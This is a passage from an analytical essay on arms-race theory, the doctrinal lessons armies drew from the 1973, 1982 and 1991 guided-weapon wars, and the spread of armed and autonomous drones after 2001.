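The outcome then depends on how hostility behaves when arsenals are large, which the simple linear equations don't describe. If hostility levels off, the two countries can fall into a repeating cycle of build-up and relaxation. If it accelerates, Faria and Martynyuk expect a runaway arms race. They conclude that beyond the threshold "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it".

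That claim goes further than the mathematics can support, because the model describes arms levels and has no variable for peace. The result also depends on each country responding late to its own costs as well as to its rival. If only the information about the rival is late, the equilibrium remains stable however long the delay, provided ab > kl, because each round of responses is still smaller than the last. Governments generally know what they are spending now, but they also sign contracts that commit them for years, so some delay in responding to costs is realistic.

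### The race as a choice

Game theory, by contrast, treats arming as a decision. Two countries each choose to arm or to show restraint, without being sure what the other will do. Whether they race depends on how they rank the four possible results. The table gives one country's ranking in three standard games, from 4 for the best result to 1 for the worst. The rival's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

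| Game | Both restrain | Only this country arms | Both arm | Only the rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival shows restraint, arming yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, it yields 2 instead of 1. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

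If the countries play the game repeatedly, restraint can benefit both. Suppose the numbers measure real gains and the rival answers any cheating by arming permanently. A country that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This only works if the rival notices the cheating. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recommends inspection for this reason. He also recommends splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side can gain much from a single breach.

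The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In this game, both countries like mutual restraint best, and a race starts only because they doubt each other. With the numbers in the table, a country should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being the only unarmed side were a catastrophe, scored at −5 instead of 1, that likelihood would have to be more than seven in eight. Two peaceful countries can fail that test because each may trust the other's present leaders but not the next ones.

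Jervis considers this fear of being caught unarmed the strongest force behind the problem. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country was safe enough even if the Soviet Union got one first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. The two sides disagreed less about Soviet intentions than about how much harm a mistake would do.

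In Chicken, the worst result is that both countries arm, and each tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

Officials sometimes think in these terms. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and been no better off, but it would have avoided the danger of a Russian railway with no British one, so the memorandum favoured building.

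These games depend on how each government ranks the possible outcomes, which nobody can observe. A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt between mistrustful players both end with two armed countries, but they call for different remedies. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country gains by arming even when it is sure its rival will not. The games also reduce the choice of which weapons to buy, and how many, to a yes or no. And they treat each government as a single person, although an arms industry or a navy may want the weapons whatever the rival does.

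### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open. Such a navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany's navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

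Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma at a given time depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attacking is compared with defending, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The balance affects arms races through cost. Suppose that 50 cents of defence cancels out a dollar of attacking force. If one state adds $100 million, its rival spends $50 million to restore its own safety, the first responds with $25 million, and so on, but the total never passes $200 million. If cancelling a dollar took $1.20, the successive additions would be $100 million, $120 million, $144 million and so on without limit. This is Richardson's stability condition, except that the weapons now help determine how strongly each state reacts. People who study drone and missile defence call this ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's the cost-exchange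 ratio.

Jervis separates this from the question of whether states gain more from striking first with their existing forces or from waiting. The second question matters most in a crisis. In 1914 Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so they hurried. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet that stayed in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

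The generals were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. They had based their expectations on Bismarck's short victories of the 1860s and 1870s, and the reports from Manchuria had not changed their minds. Jervis writes that if they had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Beliefs about what combat showed can therefore feed an arms race even when they are wrong. Jervis also notes that defence budgets before 1914 reacted sharply to increases on the other side, and that Richardson's theory fits this period well.

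If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state that only wants safety can buy defensive weapons without alarming anyone, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals that it wants more than safety. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, because a peaceful state then has to arm as an aggressor would. It nearly vanishes when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states can still make themselves safer without making others much less safe. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, states at least get some warning.

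Offensive realists, who think that states seek as much power as they can get, reject most of this theory. They argue that armies use nearly every weapon for both attack and defence, that the balance between the two is too vague to measure, and that leaders of the same period disagree about it. The history of the tank partly supports them. In the 1930s, British officers concluded from the Spanish Civil War that anti-tank guns had the advantage over tanks, while German officers prepared to attack with tanks. Defenders of the theory answer that the purpose of a single weapon does not matter, and that one should compare what would happen if both sides had it with what would happen if neither did. That comparison is more useful, but before a war people often have to guess the result.

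### More weapons or better ones

Richardson's x can rise because a country buys more of the same weapon or because it buys a better one. In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that these produce different kinds of race. A race in quantity puts a growing burden on the whole population, and a country's leaders may eventually prefer war or an agreement to continuing. In a race in quality, each new weapon makes the old stocks less valuable, and the competitors start again nearly level. The burden need not grow, because the same engineers and much of the same money move on to the next design. Huntington therefore expected races in quantity to end in war more often.

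The battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, illustrates both the idea and its weakness. It was so much better than earlier battleships that Britain's large lead in older ships lost much of its value, and Germany could compete again from a nearly equal position. But both countries then built many dreadnoughts, so an improvement in quality set off a race in quantity. Huntington also plays down the danger that the first country to get a new weapon may be tempted to use it before its rival catches up.

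Spending figures are a poor measure of races in weapon quality. A country can greatly improve its weapons on a flat budget, and the equations would then show no race.

### Looking for the reaction in the figures

Two countries' military budgets can rise together without either country reacting to the other. Both budgets may be rising with economic growth or inflation, or each government may be adding a little every year out of habit.

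Richardson compared his model with European military spending between 1908 and 1914. He added up the budgets within each alliance, arguing that combining nations smooths the statistics and takes them further from "the domain of free will". Combining the budgets also hides which country was reacting to which, and the period provides very few data points.

Later researchers had more data but had trouble estimating the individual coefficients. Lambelet (1971) fitted models of this kind to the Middle East up to 1965. The models' predictions closely matched actual spending, but many of the coefficients were not statistically significant. When all the budgets rise together, either a strong reaction with strong fatigue or a weak reaction with a large grievance can fit the rise, and researchers can't tell from the data which is right. This is a serious problem because the stability condition depends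 on the individual coefficients.

Arms-race models fit India and Pakistan better. *Lewis F Richardson*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites the economist Ron Smith, who notes some evidence over time that such models describe the two countries' military spending well. They are neighbours who have fought several wars and plan largely against each other, so the model ought to work there if it works anywhere. When a country has several rivals, its total military budget doesn't show which of them the weapons are for.

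### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson found little evidence that arms races cause wars. Historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some. He also compared 15 countries in the First World War and found no significant link between their earlier spending and either their entry into the war or their losses. But he looked at spending only three years before the war, too short a period to distinguish a race that causes a war from preparations for one already expected. He thought the danger lay in acceleration, when arms grow faster each year, but most later studies have measured only the yearly rate of growth.

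In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that, among 99 serious disputes between states, those preceded by an arms race nearly always became wars and the rest almost never did. Paul Diehl could not reproduce this result in 1983. Wallace had not published his index of arms races, which could also count a build-up by one side alone. He had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied most of the support for his claim. Diehl's own count showed only a small difference between the two groups, which could easily have been due to chance. Susan Sample then tested different definitions of an arms race on different lists of disputes, and in 1997 she concluded that the connection was real but much weaker than Wallace had thought.

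| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures come from one of several tests she ran, using Diehl's index of arms races. If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as large as hers would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars did not follow one.

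Two hostile states have reasons both to arm and to fight, so hostility may explain both the arms race and the war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the connection between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. *Just Part of the Game?* (Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, 2011) pursued this question by studying arms races within rivalries. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the differences in hostility between pairs of states.

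One such comparison covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, using a provisional measure of arms races modelled on a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler and colleagues. Of the 95 confrontations that came after both sides had begun to build up, 20 (21%) became wars with at least 1,000 deaths. Of the other 2,229, 180 (8%) did. The gap of 13 percentage points is narrower than Sample's 18 but far too wide to be chance, so hostility in general probably doesn't explain all of it, though the bitterest rivals may be the ones that race. Of the 200 wars, 180 had no mutual build-up before them, so the absence of an arms race is little reassurance.

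None of these counts supports the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito made the best theoretical case for it with a model of two nuclear powers. In their model, neither side will attack if each has enough missiles to absorb an attack and still inflict unbearable damage. An arms race that brings both sides to that point makes war less likely, and disarmament could be dangerous if it means a first strike might succeed again. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objects that these results rest on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would be deterred and what a nuclear war would be like. The argument also applies poorly to conventional arms, because it depends on weapons that can survive an attack and still threaten unbearable damage.

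In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks instead whether arming was the state's best option. If a threatening situation required the build-up, that situation is to blame for what follows, including any war. Racing may be the best choice when, for instance, attack has the advantage over defence or a new technology is about to make a leading power's weapons obsolete. The race itself is dangerous when a state arms more than its safety requires, perhaps because domestic interests have distorted its policy.

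This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because it requires judging what a government should have done with the information it had. People will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. The distinction also explains why the statistics remain so inconclusive. They count a necessary build-up and a foolish one as the same event, and telling them apart takes evidence about why each government decided to arm, which no budget series contains.

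## From 1973 to 1991: how the guided-weapon wars rewrote doctrine

Letters, drafts and memoirs sometimes record why a government armed itself, and they help to trace the effects of three wars fought with guided weapons: the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in June 1982 and the Gulf War of 1991. People still chose the targets in these wars, but machines did much more of the aiming than they had before 1939.

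### October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The first Egyptian infantry across the Suez Canal carried Soviet Sagger missiles, which a soldier steers towards a tank by signals sent down a wire. They expected Israeli tanks to counter-attack before Egypt could bring its own tanks over, so they dug in beyond the first low ridge and waited. Israeli tank companies charged them at top speed, without infantry or artillery, and could not see who was firing from up to 2,000 metres away. By early the next morning one brigade near Al Qantarah had 11 of its 50 tanks left. Israeli aircraft could do little, because radar-controlled guns and missiles protected the Egyptian troops. The Israelis regained the initiative on the ground only after they sent infantry and artillery forward with the tanks. Their pilots could support them properly once ground troops had destroyed enough missile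 sites to open gaps in the air defences.

In about three weeks, the two sides in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war together lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. American officers had spent the previous decade fighting a very different war in Vietnam. RAND's *A Tale of Two Wars and the Pitfalls of Success* (2023) points out that a foreign war fought with American equipment and tactics is one of the few ways for the United States to find out whether it chose the right weapons.

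General Creighton Abrams, the army's chief of staff, assigned the new Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), under General William DePuy, to study the war. A team visited the Middle East and reported in mid-1974 on 162 issues. DePuy feared that such a long report would get lost in the bureaucracy, so he sent Abrams his own conclusions. He argued that weapons had become so destructive that the next war might end within weeks, and that the army would have to win the first battle, probably while outnumbered. He thought tanks were still decisive but needed infantry and artillery with them to suppress the missile crews.

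Some evidence suggests that the war changed DePuy's priorities. When he wrote to Abrams in the autumn of 1973 about the matters "uppermost in my mind", he mentioned training, budgets and surplus staff but not doctrine. A year later he decided to rewrite all the army's field manuals. But most of his tactical ideas dated from his own fighting in Europe in the Second World War. He discounted Korea and Vietnam, where infantry had mattered more, as exceptions.

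DePuy also had a budget to defend. The army had recently lost two major programmes, an attack helicopter and a tank, because it could not persuade the Pentagon and Congress that they were worth the cost. He thought the army would make a stronger case if it could show how each weapon fitted into an agreed way of fighting. The Israelis seemed satisfied with the American M113 troop carrier, but DePuy concluded from their experience that the best vehicle was a new, expensive one that infantry could fight from. The army had already made that vehicle one of its top purchasing priorities for 1973.

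The war's influence is easier to see in chemical defence, where equipment captured in the fighting led the US Army to change course. The army was about to disband its Chemical Corps when Israeli troops captured Soviet-built vehicles fitted with air filters and decontamination kits. These suggested that the Soviet army was prepared to fight on contaminated ground, and the US Army's chief of staff ordered a full review of American chemical readiness.

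### Active Defense and AirLand Battle

DePuy and a small group of officers published the U.S. Army's new manual, FM 100-5, *Operations*, in July 1976. It reported that both sides' losses in the tank battles of 1973 had approached 50 percent in less than two weeks. It also emphasized accuracy. An American medium tank of the Second World War had to fire 13 rounds for an even chance of hitting a stationary tank at 1,500 metres, but a tank of the mid-1970s needed only one, which implies that the chance of a hit with each shot had risen from about 5% to 50%.

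The manual's method of defence became known as Active Defense. A covering force would meet the attackers first and find out where their main thrust was. The division commander would then move battalions sideways from quieter sectors to block it. The battalions would fire from prepared positions, fall back to the next ones and fire again, inflicting heavy losses at each step. DePuy was wary of counter-attacks because troops who leave good positions lose the advantages of defence.

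TRADOC's planners thought in exchange ratios, the number of enemy vehicles destroyed for each one lost. If 100 tanks face 500 and destroy five for each loss, both sides run out together, so the smaller force needs a ratio above five to win. Major General Paul Gorman, who ran training under DePuy, reported that Israeli crews had reached 50 to 1 in some battles and credited their skill and cohesion. Lieutenant Colonel David Tamminen of the Armor School published a war game in which the Americans lost 83 vehicles and destroyed 297, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He presented this as proof that an outnumbered force could win, although he wrote in the same article that destroying three or four enemy tanks for each American one would not be enough at odds of five to one.

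William Lind, an aide to Senator Gary Hart, submitted a critical article to *Military Review*, the US Army's own journal, within a week of the manual's publication. In September General Alexander Haig, NATO's commander in Europe, wrote to DePuy that the ultimate purpose of any defence was to regain the initiative by attacking. Other officers complained that the manual ignored morale and covered only Europe. General Donn Starry, who had helped to write it, took command of a corps in Germany and found that it did not explain how to deal with the fresh Soviet divisions that would arrive behind the first wave. The Soviet army also seemed to be giving up the single massed breakthrough, which DePuy had designed his defence to stop, in favour of several thrusts at once.

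Starry succeeded DePuy at TRADOC in 1977, and the U.S. Army's *Operations* (1982) set out a new doctrine called AirLand Battle. The manual no longer assumed orderly front lines. It told commanders to attack the enemy's approaching reserves with aircraft, artillery and jamming while other units manoeuvred against the forces in front. Junior officers were to act on their own initiative within the overall plan, since they might often be out of touch with headquarters.

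Kaufman, in *Continuity and Evolution*, argues that the historical record does not support the general view among historians that the army rejected DePuy's manual and replaced it. Starry's career supports Kaufman's argument well, since Starry helped write the first manual, oversaw much of the work on the second and had been calling for more counter-attacks since 1974. Even so, the change of approach was large, and no new war had caused it. The army worked out AirLand Battle mainly by studying how the Soviet army would attack in Germany. The 1973 war had shown American officers how quickly tanks could be lost, but, like the observers in Manchuria, they could draw more than one doctrine from the losses. According to AUSA's *Lessons from the Past*, the army needed 13 years and three manuals, the last of them in 1986, to reach a doctrine that was "right enough". It used that doctrine against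 Iraq in 1991.

### Lebanon, June 1982

The Israeli air force began planning how to destroy Soviet-built missile batteries as soon as the 1973 war ended. It was most worried about the mobile SA-6 missile. Syria began moving missile brigades into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in April 1981. The Israeli air force's commander, David Ivry, called this "crossing the red line", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War*. By 1982 Syria had 19 batteries there, 15 of them SA-6s.

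Israel flew reconnaissance drones over the valley for months to find the batteries. Soviet doctrine called for moving mobile missiles regularly and setting up dummy sites, but the Syrians mostly did neither. On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, the Israelis sent over decoy drones that looked like fighters on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage them, which revealed the radars' positions and frequencies. Crews that fired at the decoys also had fewer missiles ready for the real aircraft.

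Israeli aircraft then jammed the radars while other units fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Without radar the batteries could not aim, and strike aircraft bombed them. Small remote-controlled drones with television cameras showed commanders which batteries were still in action. When Syrian fighters came to help, an Israeli E-2C Hawkeye radar aircraft tracked them from takeoff. Jamming cut many of the pilots off from their controllers, and Israeli fighters shot them down in large numbers.

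Sources disagree on the losses. MiGFlug's *Mole Cricket 19*, on a commercial site, gives 17 of 19 batteries destroyed and 82 to 86 Syrian aircraft shot down without an Israeli loss. doc.surf's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 29 of 30 batteries, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 that Syria had in the valley. It also puts all the aircraft losses on one day, while MiGFlug's title spreads them over three. Weapons and Warfare counts one Israeli aircraft lost in more than 1,000 sorties, though that sortie total appears to cover the whole campaign. On any of these counts, it was a crushing defeat for Syria. The drones' contribution is much harder to determine, because they were part of a plan that also relied on jamming, radar-homing missiles, good pilots and a passive enemy.

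American officers studied the battle closely. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a US Air Force case study, calls it one of the most "spectacular and lopsided" operations of modern warfare. In the mid-1980s the US Navy bought the Pioneer, an Israeli-designed reconnaissance drone, and first took it to sea in 1986 aboard the battleship *Iowa*. During the Gulf War, Pioneers helped direct American battleships' fire, and some Iraqi soldiers surrendered to one of the drones.

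The Navy bought a drone derived from those that Israel had just used, which is good evidence of a demonstration effect. Israel's success had shown what drones could do in a well-planned attack. The Navy's own losses also gave it a reason to buy some quickly. In December 1983 it lost two aircraft in a raid on Syrian positions in Lebanon, and its battleships needed a way to spot targets for their guns. Americans had already built the Firebee drone and flown thousands of missions over Vietnam with versions of it, but they had let most of that work lapse after the war.

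### What China learned from two wars

China took part in neither the 1973 war nor the Gulf War, but both influenced how it planned to fight. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) identifies three major changes in Chinese military strategy since 1949 and links two of them, in 1980 and 1993, to these wars.

In the 1970s China still planned to meet a Soviet invasion by retreating to lure the enemy deep into the country. General Su Yu argued from 1974 that modern armies were too fast and destructive for this to work, and that China would have to hold its cities and strongpoints. He warned that the army's old anti-tank methods, such as throwing grenades through the crew's sight openings, would fail against Soviet armour. Many officers who supported his views cited the 1973 war. But China did not adopt a forward defence until 1980, after Deng Xiaoping had won the power struggle that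 followed Mao's death.

The response to the Gulf War was faster. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991 with weeks of bombing and a four-day ground attack. Within days of the ceasefire, China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, ordered a military-wide study of the war. Senior officers concluded that advanced technology was becoming decisive, that China's next war would probably resemble this one, and that their forces were not ready for it. Jiang Zemin, who chaired the commission, admitted in June 1991 that China's weapons and equipment lagged far behind.

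The general staff soon recommended new research on strategy, but party leaders were divided after the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. A newly appointed commission took up the question only after the leaders had settled their main quarrels in October 1992. A working group under General Zhang Wannian asked whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war and how. It finished its report on 31 December, and Jiang announced the new guideline on 13 January 1993. Under it, China would prepare to win "local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions". Zhang wanted highly mobile naval, air and missile units, which he called "fists", and advanced weapons for subduing an enemy, which he called "assassin's maces".

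Under these plans, China's armed forces rewrote their operating rules around joint action by the services and cut 700,000 personnel in two rounds, in 1997 and 2003. The ground forces shrank by 19% and the navy and air force by 11% each. New weapons took longer to introduce. *The Dragon Awakes*, a collection from the US Air Force's university, cited Western estimates of $30 to $35 billion a year for China's defence spending and expected modernisation to last well into the twenty-first century.

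The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 also helps explain why China no longer prepared mainly for invasion. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) includes it in the background to the January meeting. But China had already turned to local wars in its 1988 strategy, which did not explain how it would fight them. The Gulf War provided an answer, and the general staff linked the war to strategy months before the Soviet Union fell. Much of this evidence comes from the published speeches and memoirs of the leaders involved, who had reason to make the process look orderly and far-sighted. Still, it connects the fighting to the decision more directly than anything in DePuy's papers does.

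### Why armies changed, and whether it helped them

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces tend to keep their existing methods until a defeat or a growing threat leads civilians to intervene. The American purchase of drones fits his argument well, since it followed losses over Lebanon and was pushed through by a civilian, Navy Secretary John Lehman. The 1976 manual fits only partly. The Soviet threat was serious, but the civilian secretary of the army had asked DePuy to work on recruiting and the quality of personnel, and it was generals who changed the doctrine. China's change of strategy in 1993 fits least. Its leaders regarded their regional security as the best it had ever been, and senior officers led the change. Divisions among party leaders delayed the new strategy, which shows only that politicians could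 hold one up.

Fravel instead proposes that a state reacts when another country's war reveals a shift in how wars are fought and its own forces are unprepared for it. Under this theory, China can change its strategy without an immediate threat, provided its party leaders are united. The theory matches both Chinese cases, but they are a weak test because Fravel developed it to explain them. The US Army's reaction to the 1973 war is a better test. It supports the claim that a foreign war can expose a gap in an army's readiness, but not that the gap determines the new doctrine, since the army moved from Active Defense to AirLand Battle without another such war.

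In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Peter Rosen argued that peacetime military innovation succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new way of fighting and create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it. Such change is slow because the younger officers need years to reach high rank. The theory could explain why the US Air Force, whose leaders were pilots, did so little with drones after Vietnam. It also helps explain why most officers never accepted the 1976 manual. DePuy shut out the infantry school and the army's main doctrine centre at Fort Leavenworth, relied on a handpicked staff and published the manual in under three years. AirLand Battle had longer to develop and gained broader support, though a proper test of Rosen's theory would need evidence about who was promoted. The theory has more trouble explaining why China's strategists reacted within days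 of the Gulf War, or why the US Navy bought Pioneers before any generation of drone officers had reached high rank.

American observers of foreign wars seldom lacked access to information. According to CIMSEC's review of Brent Sterling's *Other People's Wars*, the United States sent some of its best officers to study the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War, the Spanish Civil War and the war of October 1973. Sterling's book examines why learning from these wars was nevertheless difficult. Such a history would lead one to expect that a service most readily accepts the lessons that suit its existing plans. DePuy's handling of 1973 fits this almost perfectly, from his faith in the tank to the new infantry vehicle. The rescue of the Chemical Corps does not, because the evidence contradicted what the army was about to do. China's decision in 1980 to abandon a strategy closely associated with Mao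 does not fit either, although it took seven years and a change of leader.

Armies can also learn a lesson, change accordingly and fight worse. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, finds this most likely when a state's commitments exceed its resources. Such a state then strips existing forces to pay for new ones before it has clear evidence that the new ones work. The US Army of the 1970s seemed to be at risk. It had to defend Europe against larger armies on a tight budget, and Abrams was trying to get 16 divisions out of the manpower for 13. The army might have fared worse in a war in 1977, but it was highly effective in 1991. It avoided the trade-off Kuo warns about because it had kept its airborne and helicopter-borne divisions, dropped the most rigid parts of the 1976 doctrine and received much more money in the 1980s.

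China came closer to the danger with its large cuts of 1997 and 2003, because it gave up existing units years before it had many of the new weapons. But it fought no major war that could have exposed the weakness. Israel took the least risk in 1982, because its drones were cheap additions to a strong force of crewed aircraft. If the Syrians had ignored the decoys, Israel would still have had its jammers, missiles and bombers.

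## From 2001 to 2021: how armed drones spread, and the first reports of autonomous attack

While the US Navy was buying Israeli drones to spot targets for its guns, Israel Aircraft Industries was developing the Harpy, a drone that would find and attack targets by itself. It suited battles like the one Israel had won over the Bekaa Valley. According to FlightGlobal, the Harpy circles until a radar below switches on, then dives on the radar with a 32-kilogram warhead. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge that puts the Harpy's endurance at up to nine hours. A radar crew may escape an ordinary anti-radiation missile by switching the radar off for a few minutes, but with a Harpy overhead they would have to keep it off for much longer.

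China bought Israeli Harpy drones in 1994, perhaps as many as 100. The United States approved the sale, according to DefenceTalk, though the Jamestown Foundation says it did so grudgingly. In 2004 the United States and Israel disagreed over the same drones. China had hired the manufacturer to work on them, and components probably reached Israel that August. The United States had little reason to object to spare parts and a routine overhaul, but by December it believed that Israel was upgrading the drones. American officials were most worried about a sensor that could locate a radar after its crew had switched it off. Israel had developed this technology after the original sale and used it in a newer model, which it reportedly sold to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association cites a 2004 report by a US government commission that called the Harpy a significant threat to command centres on Taiwan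 and to American forces in the region.

Flight International reported that the planned upgrade also included a datalink through which ground forces could assign specific targets to the circling drones. This would have given people more control over what a Harpy attacked, and a Harpy with targets assigned by people might have counted as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's later definitions. Washington opposed the upgrade anyway, because it was concerned about the military balance around Taiwan.

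The United States imposed sanctions on Israel's defence industry, as AFP's *Israel, US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal* (2005) records, although the Harpy contained no American-made subsystems. The two governments settled the dispute in August 2005 by agreeing to consult each other about Israel's future arms sales. A Pentagon spokesman insisted that this did not give the United States a veto, according to the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*. None of these accounts links China's purchase to the Harpy's use in combat. An autonomous weapon had spread through an ordinary arms sale, and American objections mattered afterwards largely because Israel received billions of dollars a year in American aid.

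### From one state to more than fifty

The drones that spread most widely after 2001 were large, reusable aircraft that crews flew by remote control, known as MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones. The United States successfully tested an armed version of its Predator in early 2001 and sent it to Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* dates the first strike to November 2001 and the first targeted killing, in Yemen, to a year later. Palestinians began reporting Israeli drone strikes in 2004, though Israel did not admit to any until 2022. Britain carried out its first drone strike in 2008.

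In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann counted almost a dozen states with armed drones by 2016. In November 2026 Drone Wars UK listed 54 operators. A few entries are doubtful: Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, it is unclear whether Kazakhstan's drones can fly, and Turkey says the drones in Somalia are its own. Even so, the number has more than quadrupled in ten years. Twenty-four of the 54 got their first armed drones from Turkey after the start of 2021.

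Most of the Turkish exports were Bayraktar TB2s, remotely piloted drones that carry small guided munitions. Their maker, Baykar, belongs to the family of President Erdoğan's son-in-law. The Turkish army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish PKK fighters by September.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has counted 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes between 1995 and September 2023. Its summary, *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), says that Chinese sales peaked in 2014 and that Turkey had become the largest supplier by 2021. Of the 69 armed drone sales that Turkey, China and the United States made from 2018 onwards, Turkey made 65%, China 26% and the United States 8%. These figures exclude sales by Israel and Iran. Israel leads the world in sales of loitering munitions, according to JNS's *Israel the world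 leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, which draws on the same dataset.

The ranking also changes if one counts drones instead of deals. Small Wars Journal finds that more African countries have the TB2 than any other drone, but Turkey has supplied only half as many aircraft to the continent as China has.

| Supplier | Armed-drone transfers worldwide, 1995–2023 (JNS) | Drones supplied to Africa (Small Wars Journal) |
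|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | 291 |
| China | 34 | 587 |
| United States | 12 | 247 |
| Iran | 8 | not given |
| Israel | not given | 325 |

### Why some states acquired them and others did not

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on states' adoption capacity, meaning their money to pay for it and their ability to reorganise their forces around it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have them. The theory predicts that expensive innovations that fit existing routines will spread among rich states, while cheap but disruptive ones will favour young or flexible organisations.

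Under this theory, drones should spread fairly easily. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare* notes that they cost much less than other military aircraft and that the commercial market has lowered their price further. Crews still need considerable training. But Horowitz argues that armies adopt an innovation more readily when it serves tasks they already consider critical, and nearly every state now counts fighting terrorism among those tasks.

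Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that an advanced drone is hard to build without an advanced defence industry, and hard to use without bases, secure communications and people who can identify targets in its images. Several entries in the Drone Wars UK list support this argument. Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before cancelling it in 2022, and India gave up a similar project in 2024 after more than a decade. Iraq bought Chinese CH-4s in 2015, but by 2019 it reportedly had only one that worked, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Niger received six TB2s before it had finished a base for them or trained the pilots.

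But states that cannot build a drone can buy one, and the seller can provide some of the training and support they lack. Baykar trained Qatar's pilots for four months and promised two years of support. Contractors probably fly the drones in eastern Libya. The difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe therefore limit who can make advanced drones, and who can use them well, more than who owns them.

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017), one of two statistical studies of which states acquired drones, compared the influence of states' interests and their capacity. It found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were also more likely to develop armed programmes than governments that mixed features of the two. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated models.

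Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied only armed drones, from 1994 to 2019, and separately examined which states pursued them and which obtained them. The type of government made no significant difference through 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. They attribute this change to the entry into the market of China, which was willing to sell to governments that had previously found few suppliers. States that sought higher international status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, whatever their security needs.

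These results suggest that much of the spread came from a change in what states could buy rather than from a new war. They do not measure how far one country's success with drones led others to buy them. The data also end just before Turkey's sales rose sharply. Turkey has since sold to Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as to authoritarian governments, so the advantage that non-democracies gained from China's entry into the market may have shrunk.

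### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020. On 27 September it attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other states recognise as Azerbaijani but that Armenians had controlled since the war of 1991–94. Azerbaijan won after 44 days of fighting.

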